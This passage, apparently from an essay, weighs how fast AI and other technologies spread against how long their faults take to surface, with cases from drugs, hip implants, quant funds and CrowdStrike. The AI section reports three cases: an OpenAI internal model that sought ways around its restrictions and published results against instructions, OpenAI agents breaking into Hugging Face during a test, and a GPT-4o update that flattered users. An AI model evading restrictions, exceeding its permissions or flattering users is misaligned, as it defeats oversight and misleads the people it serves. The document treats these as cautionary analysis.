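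LeadDev quotes Daniel Russo, an academic who did not work on the study, as saying, "Trying is social; staying is about fit." The Microsoft data only partly support this, and the study didn't measure fit directly. Murphy-Hill and colleagues counted engineers as staying if they used the tool on at least five of their first fourteen days. Engineers who had been submitting at least two code changes a week had 31% higher odds of staying than those who had submitted none, which makes sense if the tool suits people who write a lot of code. Those who had already used an AI assistant in their code editor were more likely to try the new tool but 12% to 15% less likely to stay, perhaps because they had something familiar to return to. But engineers with many users in their wider group had 66% higher odds of staying, a stronger link than the one with coding activity.

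The study also can't show that the engineers influenced one another. People who do similar work often sit in the same part of a company and may take up a tool for the same reason, which is the reflection problem again. The link was weaker for close collaborators than for the wider group, which is slight evidence against simple copying, since engineers see more of their reviewers' work. If a senior manager told the whole group to use the tool, that would produce the stronger link with the wider group. The researchers acknowledge both problems. They also acknowledge that their employer, Microsoft, sells AI tools and owns the maker of this one.

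Engineers at the same firm aren't competitors, and none of them loses customers when a colleague starts using Copilot. The study is more useful as evidence of how quickly a tool can spread inside a firm once the firm has made it available, and so of how long the shallow phase may last. Strong clustering among people who worked near each other was visible within four months. A hospital that wants to try an AI system in one department first may have to stop other departments from using it too.

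### Firms that hire like their rivals

In *Herding Toward AI*, Godoy, Zhong and colleagues (2026) examined actual competitors. They used the skills that employees list in their online work profiles to measure how closely each firm's AI talent followed that of its peers. They found that following peers was associated with about $630,000 more in capital investment when firms also had "absorptive capacity", the ability to understand and use what they copy.

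*AI skill herding and capital investment* (Masi, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a longer paper from the same research project, contradicts this on an important point. It finds that following peers brings in capital when the researchers measure it from job advertisements, but not when they measure it from employees' profiles. It gives the same $630,000 as the gain for a firm that normally attracts $1 million a year, has strong technical staff and is near a centre of AI research. A firm in the same kind of place without such staff loses about $510,000. Until the researchers explain the difference, the safest reading is that investors may reward some firms for resembling their rivals, but it isn't clear which kind of resemblance they reward.

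If the job-advertisement result is right, managers have a financial reason to announce AI plans when their rivals do, whether or not the plans are good. This resembles the reputational herding in Scharfstein and Stein's model, with investors in place of the labour market. However, this incentive would synchronise announcements more than use, and advertising for an AI engineer does not expose anyone to a faulty system. Neither paper shows that firms copied others, because firms with similar products would need similar skills anyway.

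### Different adoption dates, the same model

When a developer switches every customer to a new model at once, having subscribed at different times gives firms no protection against faults in that model. Warning time for those faults starts at the switch, so it matters how many firms depend on the same developer.

Only a few developers share the market for paid AI services. In the Ramp data that the St. Louis Fed published in October 2026, OpenAI gained business customers quickly in 2023 and kept growing through most of 2025, then levelled off. Anthropic's growth accelerated sharply in early 2026, and it became the provider that the most Ramp customers paid for. xAI remained much smaller. The providers' customer shares overlap because a firm can pay several of them, and the data exclude free use of Google's models.

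Anthropic's rise suggests that firms can take up another developer's model without much trouble, which is reassuring if one model turns out to be faulty. But it also means that one developer's share of business customers can grow much faster than AI adoption as a whole. The nine-year curve for "using AI" would not slow a rush to a popular new model, because most of the firms joining the rush would already be AI users.

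Firms may also share a model without knowing it. Shortly after the Microsoft study ended, the company announced that most of its engineers would lose access to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and should move to Copilot CLI. Murphy-Hill and colleagues report that when they used GitHub Copilot to prepare their paper, it ran mostly on Anthropic's Claude models. An engineer could therefore change products and still use the same model, with any faults it had.

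Suppose that ten banks each use an AI model with a 5% chance per year of developing a serious fault. If they use ten unrelated models, there is about a 40% chance each year that at least one bank is affected, and almost no chance that all ten are. If they share one model, there is a 5% chance that all ten are affected and a 95% chance that none is. The average is half a bank a year in both cases, but failures of the shared model are rarer and affect every bank at once. A regulator watching the banks that share a model would probably see several years without an incident and might conclude that the model was safe.

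Computer scientists call this kind of shared dependence algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting one crop everywhere. It can do harm even when the shared system doesn't fail. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan considered two firms that hire from the same pool of applicants. Each can use its own reviewers or a more accurate ranking program that is available to both. As in the adoption races, each firm may do best to use the program whatever the other does, and yet the two firms together hire worse people than if both had kept their reviewers. With one shared ranking, the firm that chooses second takes the next name on the list, without an independent second opinion on the applicants.

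Buying from different developers helps less than the example of the ten banks suggests, because different models make similar mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. If the ten banks' models make the same mistake about a customer, all ten banks may wrongly refuse her.

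Adoption is less staggered when firms share a model, but developers and their customers can restore some of the staggering. A developer can stage access to an update by moving a few customers to the new model first and waiting before moving the rest. A customer that can stay on the old version for three months can learn from other firms' experience with the new one during that time. Waiting helps only if other firms don't wait too, and a firm whose rivals already have the better model may not want to wait.

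## How long faults take to surface

A bank that waits three months to switch to a new AI model can learn from other firms' experience only if the model's faults appear within that time. Some faults appear within minutes and others take years, and people may then take years more to act. Records from medicine, finance and software give a rough idea of both delays, and so of how slowly a technology must spread for early users' experience to protect later users.

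### From the first sign to a halt

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a technology spreads along a logistic curve and that somebody notices a fault when 5% of possible users have adopted it. Stopping further adoption then takes some time. The same formula as for the AI surveys gives these results:

| Time from 10% to 90% adoption | Adoption if a halt takes six months | One year | Three years | Time from 5% to 90% |
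|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 6% | 8% | 16% | 11.7 years |
| 2 years | 14% | 32% | 97% | 2.3 years |
| 1 year | 32% | 81% | Over 99% | 1.2 years |

The last column is the warning time, if 90% counts as near-universal adoption.

American firms are adopting AI at close to the ten-year pace. At that pace, even a regulator who needs three years to act can protect five-sixths of possible users. If adoption takes one year, a regulator who acts in six months instead of twelve protects about half of all possible users. Responding quickly therefore matters most when adoption is fast.

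These figures probably make fast adoption look safer than it is, because they assume somebody notices the fault at 5% adoption, however quickly adoption happens. If 1% of users have the technology at launch, reaching 5% takes nearly four years at the ten-year pace but four and a half months at the one-year pace. At the faster pace, many faults that would show up within four years would still be hidden when adoption reached 5%.

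### Enough users and enough time

How soon people notice a fault depends partly on how rare it is. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains the "rule of three", which drug-safety specialists use. If none of the n patients in a trial suffers a particular harm, the true risk could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For example, if a trial of 1,000 patients has no cases of liver failure, the risk could still be as high as about three in 1,000.

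The same rule gives the number of users needed to find a harm of known rarity. If a harm affects one user in 10,000, it takes about 30,000 users for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. One case seldom convinces anybody, and a 95% chance of seeing at least three takes about 63,000.

A developer whose AI system has a billion users could look for quite rare harms by first releasing it to 30,000 of them, or 0.003%. Faults that affect whole organisations are harder to find. If a fault affects one hospital in 10,000, a country may have too few hospitals to reveal it even after all of them have adopted the system.

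If a harm takes two years to develop, a month-long test won't reveal it, even with a million users. The first stage of a staged release therefore has to be large enough to catch rare harms and long enough to catch slow ones. A harm that strikes one user in 10,000 after six months calls for 30,000 users and six months. A large developer can easily find 30,000 users, but waiting six months is hard when rivals are catching up. Competition pushes developers to shorten the test, and adding users can't make up for the lost time.

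### What happened to every new drug

Drugs provide unusually good base rates because researchers can follow every new one, including those that never cause trouble. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 through 2010. Over a median of 11.7 years, 71 of them (32%) had a safety event after approval: a withdrawal for safety reasons, a new boxed warning (a prominent warning on the label) or a public safety notice from the FDA. Only three were withdrawn.

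The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years, and the middle half of first events came between 2.5 and 6.0 years after approval. According to MDedge, the researchers' explanation is that most trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, so rare or slow harms can only show up afterwards.

For comparison, suppose a technology starts at 1% adoption, follows a logistic curve and has a fault that takes as long to produce official action as these drugs' faults did:

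| Time from 10% to 90% adoption | Adoption after 2.5 years | After 4.2 years | After 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| 5 years | 8% | 29% | 66% |
| 2 years | 71% | 99% | Over 99% |

Slow adoption would protect most users from a typical drug-like fault, while a two-year climb would protect almost nobody.

AI faults may well surface sooner than drug faults. Trials have already removed the drug faults that show quickly, leaving the slow ones. People can also use a popular AI model millions of times in its first week. And the drug figures measure the time until the FDA acted, though somebody usually suspected the problem earlier. But drugs have a regulator that collects reports of harm and can order changes, and AI has nothing as well established.

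Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, in *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (2026), extended the count to 560 drugs approved through 2019 and found later safety actions for 23.2%. A 2007 law gave the FDA more power to require studies and monitor drugs after approval. Among drugs that had an action within five years, the median wait fell from 3.1 years before the law took effect to 1.8 years afterwards. These waits are shorter than Downing's partly because they exclude actions after year five. Over the whole period, the difference in time to first action could be due to chance. According to AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*, the researchers think the new powers may have sped up some actions, but their study can't establish the cause.

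Drugs for rare diseases took about eight times as long to reach their first safety action as other recent drugs. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range of about 2 to 28, but it fits the rule of three. If a drug has only 100,000 possible users, a harm that affects one in 10,000 may not appear until 30% of them have taken it. The researchers also attribute the delay to the difficulty of spotting problems in small groups of patients.

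People also find more harm when they are required to look for it. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) examined 52 cancer drugs that the FDA had approved early on limited evidence, and found that 69.2% had a later safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. This is far above the rate for drugs in general, partly because the researchers also counted ordinary new label warnings. Of the 13 drugs whose FDA-required follow-up studies included safety analyses, 12 had a later safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. The FDA may have required these analyses for the drugs that worried it most, but the researchers think active monitoring may also make harm easier to detect.

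### A vaccine stopped within a year

RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants, shows how quickly even a rare harm can surface. The FDA approved it on 31 August 1998. By 7 July 1999, there were reports of 15 vaccinated infants with intussusception, a blockage in which one part of the bowel slides into the next. US authorities suspended vaccination, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine on 15 October 1999, by which time there were 101 confirmed cases, according to *The dichotomy of pathogens and allergens in vaccination approaches*.

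The vaccine caused only about one extra case for every 10,000 infants who received it. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* puts the normal rate at 18 to 56 cases per 100,000 infants during the first year of life, so ten or so extra cases among 100,000 vaccinated infants would have been easy to miss if they had been spread over a year. But *Intussusception following rotavirus vaccination* reports that the risk was highest three to seven days after the first dose, when the odds of a blockage were about 37 times the normal level. A group of 100,000 infants would normally have less than one case in any five-day period, so several cases within days of a dose stood out.

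People also knew to look for intussusception. The trials before approval were too small to measure the risk, but they had produced a few cases. Although these were too few to rule out chance or block the vaccine, experts recommended watching for more. *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* describes how the condition was listed on the package insert as a possible side effect and given a search term in the national system for reporting vaccine injuries.

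Withdrawing RotaShield delayed efforts to reduce rotavirus disease worldwide, according to *Intussusception in children under five years of age in Enugu, Nigeria*. The virus was killing between 352,000 and 592,000 people a year, mostly in poor countries, and in trials the vaccine had prevented 70% to 90% of severe cases. In a country where many infants died of rotavirus, the vaccine would probably have saved many more lives than it endangered. People who find a fault early have more time to decide what to do about it, but they can still make a bad decision.

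Later rotavirus vaccines had much larger trials, but some still carry a risk of one to six extra cases of intussusception per 100,000 infants in several countries. By the rule of three, a trial would need between 50,000 and 300,000 vaccinated infants to have a good chance of seeing at least one such case. When India introduced its own vaccine, ROTAVAC, the trials had again been too small to measure this risk. Researchers therefore used a form of staged access, a pilot rollout in three states, to look for this specific harm within a set period after each dose. *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine* reports no increase in the three weeks after any dose.

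### A hip implant that took seven

The ASR hip implant failed much more slowly, and the people responsible for it were slow to respond. DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, introduced it in 2003. Both surfaces of the joint were metal and could release particles that damage the surrounding tissue as they wore. Wienroth, McCormack and Joyce (2014) explain in *Precaution, governance and the failure of medical implants* that it reached the European market through a fast-track rule for implants similar to one already on sale. With an earlier metal-on-metal design, only one of 440 implants had needed replacement over an average of 3.3 years. The ASR's history is a reason to be careful when a developer presents a new version as a small step from the last one.

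In 2007 the Australian joint registry reported that unusually many patients with the ASR hip needed repeat surgery. In 2009 the registry for England and Wales reported that 7.5% needed it within three years, above the British benchmark of about 3%. DePuy withdrew the ASR from Australia at the end of 2009 and from the rest of the world in August 2010. By then, about 93,000 patients had received an ASR, according to *Living with a recalled implant*. Surgeons have implanted more than one million metal-on-metal hips since 1996, and less than a tenth of them were ASRs.

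A clear sign of the fault therefore took about four years to appear, and the global recall took about three more. Faster adoption would have done little to shorten the first delay. Among 400 patients, the benchmark would allow about 12 replacements in three years, while a rate of 7.5% gives 30, a difference too large to be explained by chance. A few hundred patients were enough to reveal the fault, but only after several years with the implant.

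The second delay was avoidable. DePuy at first advised surgeons to change how they fitted the implant. The registry for England and Wales became confident that there was a problem only after analysing its 2008 data, and it did not report the ASR to the British regulator until April 2010. If surgeons used the implant at a steady rate, about 35,000 of the 93,000 patients received it after the end of 2007. The recall came too late for all of them, because removing the implant required another operation. DePuy never accepted that the implant was defective, though in 2013 Johnson & Johnson offered about $2.47 billion to settle some 8,000 American claims.

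The fault did at least show up in the registries. A registry records which implant each patient received and whether a surgeon later replaced it, so researchers can compare one make with another. Complaint counts don't allow this comparison, because a popular implant can attract more complaints than a rare one even if it is safer. *Long-Term Outcomes of Articular Surface Replacement (ASR) Implant in Hip Arthroplasty* reports that, in the Australian data, surgeons had replaced 10.9% of ASR resurfacing implants within five years, compared with 4% of implants of all other makes.

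A registry for AI would record which organisations run which version of a model and what goes wrong with each version. It would be most useful if someone also had a duty to act on it. Wienroth and colleagues conclude that the British system failed patients even though it had the evidence, and they note that industry held nearly a quarter of the seats on the registry's steering committee.

### Injuries too rare for one surgeon to notice

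Keyhole gallbladder surgery spread much faster than most of the technologies in Mansfield's study. American surgeons began using it in 1989, and 81% of general surgeons had adopted it by early 1992, according to *Diffusion of laparoscopic cholecystectomy among general surgeons in the United States* (1995). If 1% were using it in mid-1989, a logistic curve through those two points goes from 10% to 90% in about two years, as in the middle row of the first table.

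The surgeon works through small cuts, watches a flat picture on a screen, and cannot feel the tissue. This makes it easier to mistake the main bile duct for the smaller duct that the operation is meant to cut. *The Revolution in Surgery That Saves Millions of Lives*, a 2026 review, reports that bile-duct injuries rose from less than 0.2% of operations to between 0.5% and 1.5% in the early 1990s. In one statewide audit, repairs of damaged ducts nearly tripled between 1988 and 1992.

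Individual surgeons could hardly have noticed the rise in injuries. A surgeon who removes 50 gallbladders a year would cause an injury about once in ten years at a rate of 0.2%, and about once in four years at 0.5%. A single injury in her second year with the new method would look like bad luck. Only someone who combined many surgeons' results could see the pattern, and by then most surgeons had already switched.

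Early critics wanted to restrict the operation to specialised centres, and some major university hospitals banned it, according to *Laparoscopic and Robot-Assisted Hepatic Surgery*. It spread first through other hospitals. *Laparoscopic cholecystectomy* reports that when the American Medical Association assessed the operation in 1991, 35 of its 40 panellists stressed that surgeons should practise on animals and then operate under expert supervision. Most early adopters instead took a course of one to three days and then operated unsupervised. The US National Institutes of Health held the conference that produced its official statement, *Gallstones and Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, in September 1992, after four-fifths of surgeons had adopted the operation.

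Competition probably played a part, since surgeons who offered only the old operation could lose patients to those who offered the new one. But patients had good reason to prefer smaller cuts, and the method might have spread nearly as quickly without competition.

The injuries became rarer as surgeons gained experience. *Bile Duct Injuries in Connection With 2500 Laparoscopic Cholecystectomies* (Schmidt, Ezer and Antal, 1997) reports 17 injuries in a Hungarian hospital over four and a half years, a rate of 0.68%, but the rate fell to 0.14% in the last part of that period. *Bile Duct Injury During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Bidarmaghz, Sabat and colleagues, 2024) reports that large studies now find rates of 0.08% to 0.3%, although the injuries tend to be more severe than those from open surgery. The operation was worth adopting. The harm came largely from thousands of surgeons being beginners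 at the same time, with too few experienced colleagues to supervise them. A slower start would have let more of them learn from other surgeons' experience with their first fifty patients.

### Harm that comes from crowding

Early users can't reveal scale-dependent harm, because there is little of it while users are few. Suppose, again for illustration, that total harm grows with the square of adoption, since each user's harm depends on how many others there are. At 5% adoption, harm is 0.25% of its level at full adoption, and at 10% it is 1%. If people notice the harm at 10% adoption and take a year to act, adoption on the ten-year curve will be 15% by then and harm about 2%. On the one-year curve, adoption will be 90% and harm 81%.

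Something like this happened in the week of 6 August 2007 to a group of "quant" hedge funds, which choose shares by computer model. Many quant funds try to make money whether the market rises or falls. That week, several of the most consistently profitable ones suffered losses they had thought practically impossible, although the overall stock market was fairly calm for the first few days.

Funds don't disclose their trades, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, reconstructed events by simulating a simple strategy of the same type. Each day, the strategy bought the shares that had done worst the day before and bet against those that had done best, expecting prices to partly reverse. With as much borrowing as they thought realistic, it lost just over a quarter of its money in three days, then regained about 70% of that loss on the fourth. The press reported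 that real funds had lost 5% to 30% so far that month.

Khandani and Lo think at least one large fund had to sell its holdings quickly, perhaps because it needed cash after losses on mortgages. The sales moved prices against every fund with similar holdings, and those funds then sold too. Many had similar holdings because they had built their models from the same historical data and often used the same commercial software to measure risk. Khandani and Lo stress that this account is tentative and rests on indirect evidence.

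Nine years earlier, in August 1998, Russia defaulted on its debt and funds that traded bonds had to sell in a panic, but a simulation of the same share strategy showed no sign of strain. Far more money then went into such strategies, and the simulated strategy's average daily return before borrowing fell from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.13% in 2007. To earn as much as before, a fund would have needed total positions of almost nine times its capital, up from two. An investor who relied on the 1998 result would have missed the danger created by more people making the same trades.

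Falling returns were a visible sign of crowding for years before anyone lost money from it, but each fund knew only its own positions. More immediate signs came late. Khandani and Lo's follow-up study, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2011), found that funds had been selling throughout July, with a short burst on 1 August, only days before the worst losses. For harm of this kind, a regulator can probably get an earlier warning by counting the firms that rely on the same system than by waiting for one to report damage. Gans is right that wide use reveals such harm, but by then the harm is close to its full size.

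Each fund was prudent to cut its risk, but by doing so together they pushed prices further against themselves, and those that had sold missed much of the recovery. A regulator who told every bank to switch off the same AI trading system on the same morning might cause a similar rush to exit.

### Seventy-eight minutes

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed Windows computers running its software. It released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. But many of the affected devices belonged to organisations that run critical services. The outage grounded flights, took broadcasters off the air and left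 people without access to banking and health care, Insurance Journal (2024) reported.

CrowdStrike found the fault and withdrew the update within 78 minutes. That would be very quick for a drug or an implant, but millions of machines had already received the update. Withdrawing it protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had crashed. By 29 July, the number of Windows machines online was back to about 99% of its usual level.

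CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces a crash in July to a feature introduced in February, which expected 21 pieces of data when the program supplied only 20. The company's tests, and four updates in March and April, accepted any value for the 21st piece, so the program never tried to read it. More than four months of trouble-free use therefore hadn't tested that part of the feature. One of the July updates required a particular value, and computers crashed when the program tried to read data that wasn't there.

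CrowdStrike already released its main software in stages. Its own staff used a new version first, then some early adopters, then everybody else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It didn't do this for the smaller updates that let the software detect new kinds of attack, because they were meant as a quick response.

After the outage, CrowdStrike began releasing these updates in stages too. Each now goes to a small group first and then to successively larger ones. Before each step, the company pauses to check for crashes and other problems, and it can withdraw the update if it finds any. Customers also have more control over when and where they receive updates. If the July update had gone first to 1% of the 8.5 million machines, followed by an hour's wait, about 85,000 would have crashed. The same wait would delay an urgent defence against a new attack by an hour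 for the other 99%.

An AI developer that can change the model behind a billion accounts overnight is in much the same position as CrowdStrike was, even if its customers signed up gradually. Staged updates are an easy remedy for faults that show at once, but a pause of an hour, or even a week, would not have helped with a fault like the ASR's.

### The failures people remember

These cases show how early warning can fail but not how often it does, because they are a biased sample. They are well known mostly because many people were hurt or a lot of money was lost. If a first customer reports a fault and the developer fixes it within a week, nobody holds an inquiry. Microsoft calls incidents like the CrowdStrike outage infrequent, and although it has an interest in reassuring its customers, it is surely right that they are.

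The drug studies are a better guide to how often faults occur because they include every new drug in a given period. About two-thirds of those approved from 2001 through 2010 had no later safety event during the study, and only 1.4% of the 560 in the larger group left the market for safety reasons. Most new drugs, then, had no serious hidden fault that anyone discovered.

But even a complete list of drugs can record only the faults found so far. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an older study in which half of all new boxed warnings came within seven years of a drug's introduction. The other half came later, so a drug with no known serious fault after seven years could still have one.

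## What AI developers found in limited and in broad releases

AI models are replaced much faster than drugs. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and withdrew it from most subscribers that August, when GPT-5 came out. If an AI fault took four years to show, as the typical drug fault did, the model would have been replaced long before. A developer can therefore learn about its next model from early use only if faults appear within weeks or months. Two cases from AI developers and one from a driverless taxi company suggest that some faults appear that soon, whether a small group of staff or hundreds of millions of people are using the system.

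### A model that only OpenAI's staff had

In 2026 OpenAI gave a limited group inside the company a model that could work alone on one problem for days. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met an obstacle, but this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for a way around its restrictions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's existing tests had missed these failures, partly because each action could look harmless even when the whole series led to something OpenAI would not have approved.

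OpenAI paused access. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole task and can interrupt it. It then reran a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. Several weeks after it began restoring limited access, the company had seen no serious evasion.

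This is close to an ideal case for gradual deployment, since few people had the system, somebody was watching it and OpenAI could switch it off. But OpenAI was reporting on itself, and it didn't say how many people used the system or how long the failures took to appear. It also checked the new monitor against failures OpenAI already knew about, which is a weak test of how the monitor would handle unfamiliar ones.

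The model affected people outside the company even though it had few users. In one case it published a result on a public website, although its instructions were to share it only with colleagues. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but outside researchers had already seen the idea and used it, and a rival company's model later used it too.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the incident as one reason for strengthening safeguards at every stage of training. Neither Hugging Face nor any customer had adopted these agents. Staged access protects people from harm that comes from using a system, but an agent that can act on the internet can harm people who have never used it.

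### An update that flattered its users

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, went to far more people. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. The fault was clear by Sunday, and that night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

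At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Not all of them will have used the new version in those few days, but even a tenth would be 50 million people.

Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, though none of the tests it used to approve launches measured flattery. OpenAI had also given the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' response. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

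The small user trial was a form of staged access, and it was probably large enough. By the rule of three, 300 conversations would usually reveal a fault that appears in one conversation in a hundred. The trial failed because OpenAI measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. More testers would only have confirmed the wrong conclusion. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, and it thinks this probably made the flattery worse, so users' approval influenced both how the model was trained and whether it was judged ready.

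The case also complicates the advice to change little at a time. OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle and didn't announce it in advance. But the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, and the company suspects that together they caused the flattery. To be able to trace a fault, a developer may have to release such changes separately, which takes longer.

OpenAI reversed the update quickly because the fault was obvious. The harms it feared from flattery, such as emotional dependence and damage to mental health, could take much longer than a weekend to appear. If the model had been only a little more flattering than before, users might not have complained, and these harms could have built up for months.

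OpenAI responded by adding flattery tests to its launch process. It also promised to block launches over poor behaviour even when the ratings looked good, and planned to test some updates first with volunteers who would give direct feedback. A few volunteers who can explain what feels wrong may well be more useful than many more users who only give a rating.

### Waymo's freeways

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, expands one city or type of road at a time. It began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. A year later it offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

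Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reported that Waymo paused its freeway rides in May 2026 because of problems in construction zones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the American road-safety regulator, the software sometimes failed to recognise a freeway construction zone, or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, so a car could enter the zone and drive through at speed. The filing put the number of recalled vehicles at 3,871. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reported that this was the sixth recall for Waymo's fleet.

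Waymo made changes and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and the company stopped freeway rides in its other markets the same day. A spokesperson said the recent construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

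In some ways this is a success for gradual expansion. The fault was discovered before it hurt anyone, and Waymo responded to trouble in California by also protecting passengers in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It could do this easily because it owns every car. If hundreds of competing taxi firms had bought the cars, some might have kept driving on freeways while their rivals stopped.

But the fault led to the first pause only after about six months of public service, and the repair lasted little more than three months. California's regulator found that cars were still entering construction zones despite the changes. A developer can find a fault early and wrongly believe it has fixed it, so gradual deployment must also allow time to test repairs.

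*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that over more than 270 million driverless miles to June 2026, the company counted 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than comparable human drivers would have had. Waymo (2026) estimates that it prevented 841 injury crashes. Together, these figures imply that its cars were in about 185 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,026.

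These figures don't rule out a serious fault on freeways. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets, and an average over many city miles can hide a problem on a road type the company added recently. Sataua also quotes Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher, who cautions that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles. Many of the 270 million miles were therefore driven by versions no longer in use.

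| Release | Who had the system when the fault appeared | Time from release to fault | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | A limited group inside OpenAI | Not given | Paused access, then restored it with new safeguards |
| GPT-4o update | Users of a service with 500 million people a week | About 2 days | Restored the old version within about 2 more days |
| Waymo's freeway rides | Passengers in some of its cities | About 6 months | Paused rides, restored them, then paused them again |

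The number of users doesn't by itself explain these times. Flattery can appear in almost any conversation, whereas Waymo's fault appeared only when a car met a closed construction zone. OpenAI also didn't need hundreds of millions of users to discover that its model flattered them, since its expert testers had already sensed that something was wrong. Broad release mainly made the fault too obvious to ignore. As with the recalls, published cases like these can't show how often either kind of release reveals faults.

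### A new flagship model every eight days

On average, developers now have less time between models. In *The Release Clock*, Segreto counted flagship releases from seven developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot. There were 12 in 2024, an average of 29 days apart, and 24 in 2025, an average of 14 days apart. In the first half of 2026 there were 23, or about one every eight days.

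The gap between one company's releases is much longer, and it matters more for learning from one system to the next. Segreto's counts imply that the average company released a flagship every 106 days in 2025 and every 55 days in early 2026. Individual release dates roughly fit these averages. OpenAI's releases of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 in 2025 were 97 days apart, and its releases of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in 2026 were 49 days apart. Anthropic released four versions of Claude Mythos, its most capable line, between April and November 2026, at intervals of 63, 84 and 69 days.

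SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) examined five developers separately and found shorter gaps between model releases at two of them but not at the other three. The averages give a minor revision the same weight as a large advance.

At the average rates, the number of newer flagships on the market by the time a fault appears would be roughly:

| Time before the fault appears | From the same company, 2025 pace | From the same company, early 2026 pace | From all seven companies, early 2026 pace |
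|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 months | 2 | 3 | 23 |
| 2 years | 7 | 13 | 93 |

A company can therefore learn from an obvious fault well before its next release. OpenAI published its long account of the flattering update a week after the rollout, soon enough to help most rivals too. If a fault takes as long to show as Waymo's did, the company will have released about three newer models by then. Finding the fault still helps, because the newest model may have it too, but more people will have used models with the fault.

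OpenAI could have watched people use its earlier models for years without seeing how the long-running model would behave, because the earlier models gave up when they met an obstacle and the new one was more persistent. The company found out by giving the new model to a small group. When a new capability causes the fault, limited early access to the new system can be more useful than long experience with the old one.

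Competition makes it harder to take that time. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), which uses a broader count of 223 releases from ten developers, also tracked how quickly one benchmark leader replaced another. Averaged over the latest five changes, the gap fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 a year later, then rose to 28 by July 2026. A company that holds back its best model for a month might find that it is no longer the best. The recent rise is a little encouraging because it gives a leading developer more time before a rival overtakes it. But at least 61 of the 223 models had downloadable weights, so their developers cannot fully recall them.

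### Safeguards that depend on what rivals do

Competition can affect a developer's safeguards as well as its timetable. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out the company's rules for severe risks. Under its section on "marginal risk", the extra risk that one more model adds, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires for its own systems if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

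To adjust its safeguards under the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the other developer has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, remain more protective than the other developer and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when the framework appeared.

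OpenAI wasn't the only company with such a rule. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit, studied the safety frameworks that 13 organisations had published by October 2025. They found that at least six referred, explicitly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Some references are vague. Microsoft and Amazon, for example, ask how much a model adds to tools people can already get.

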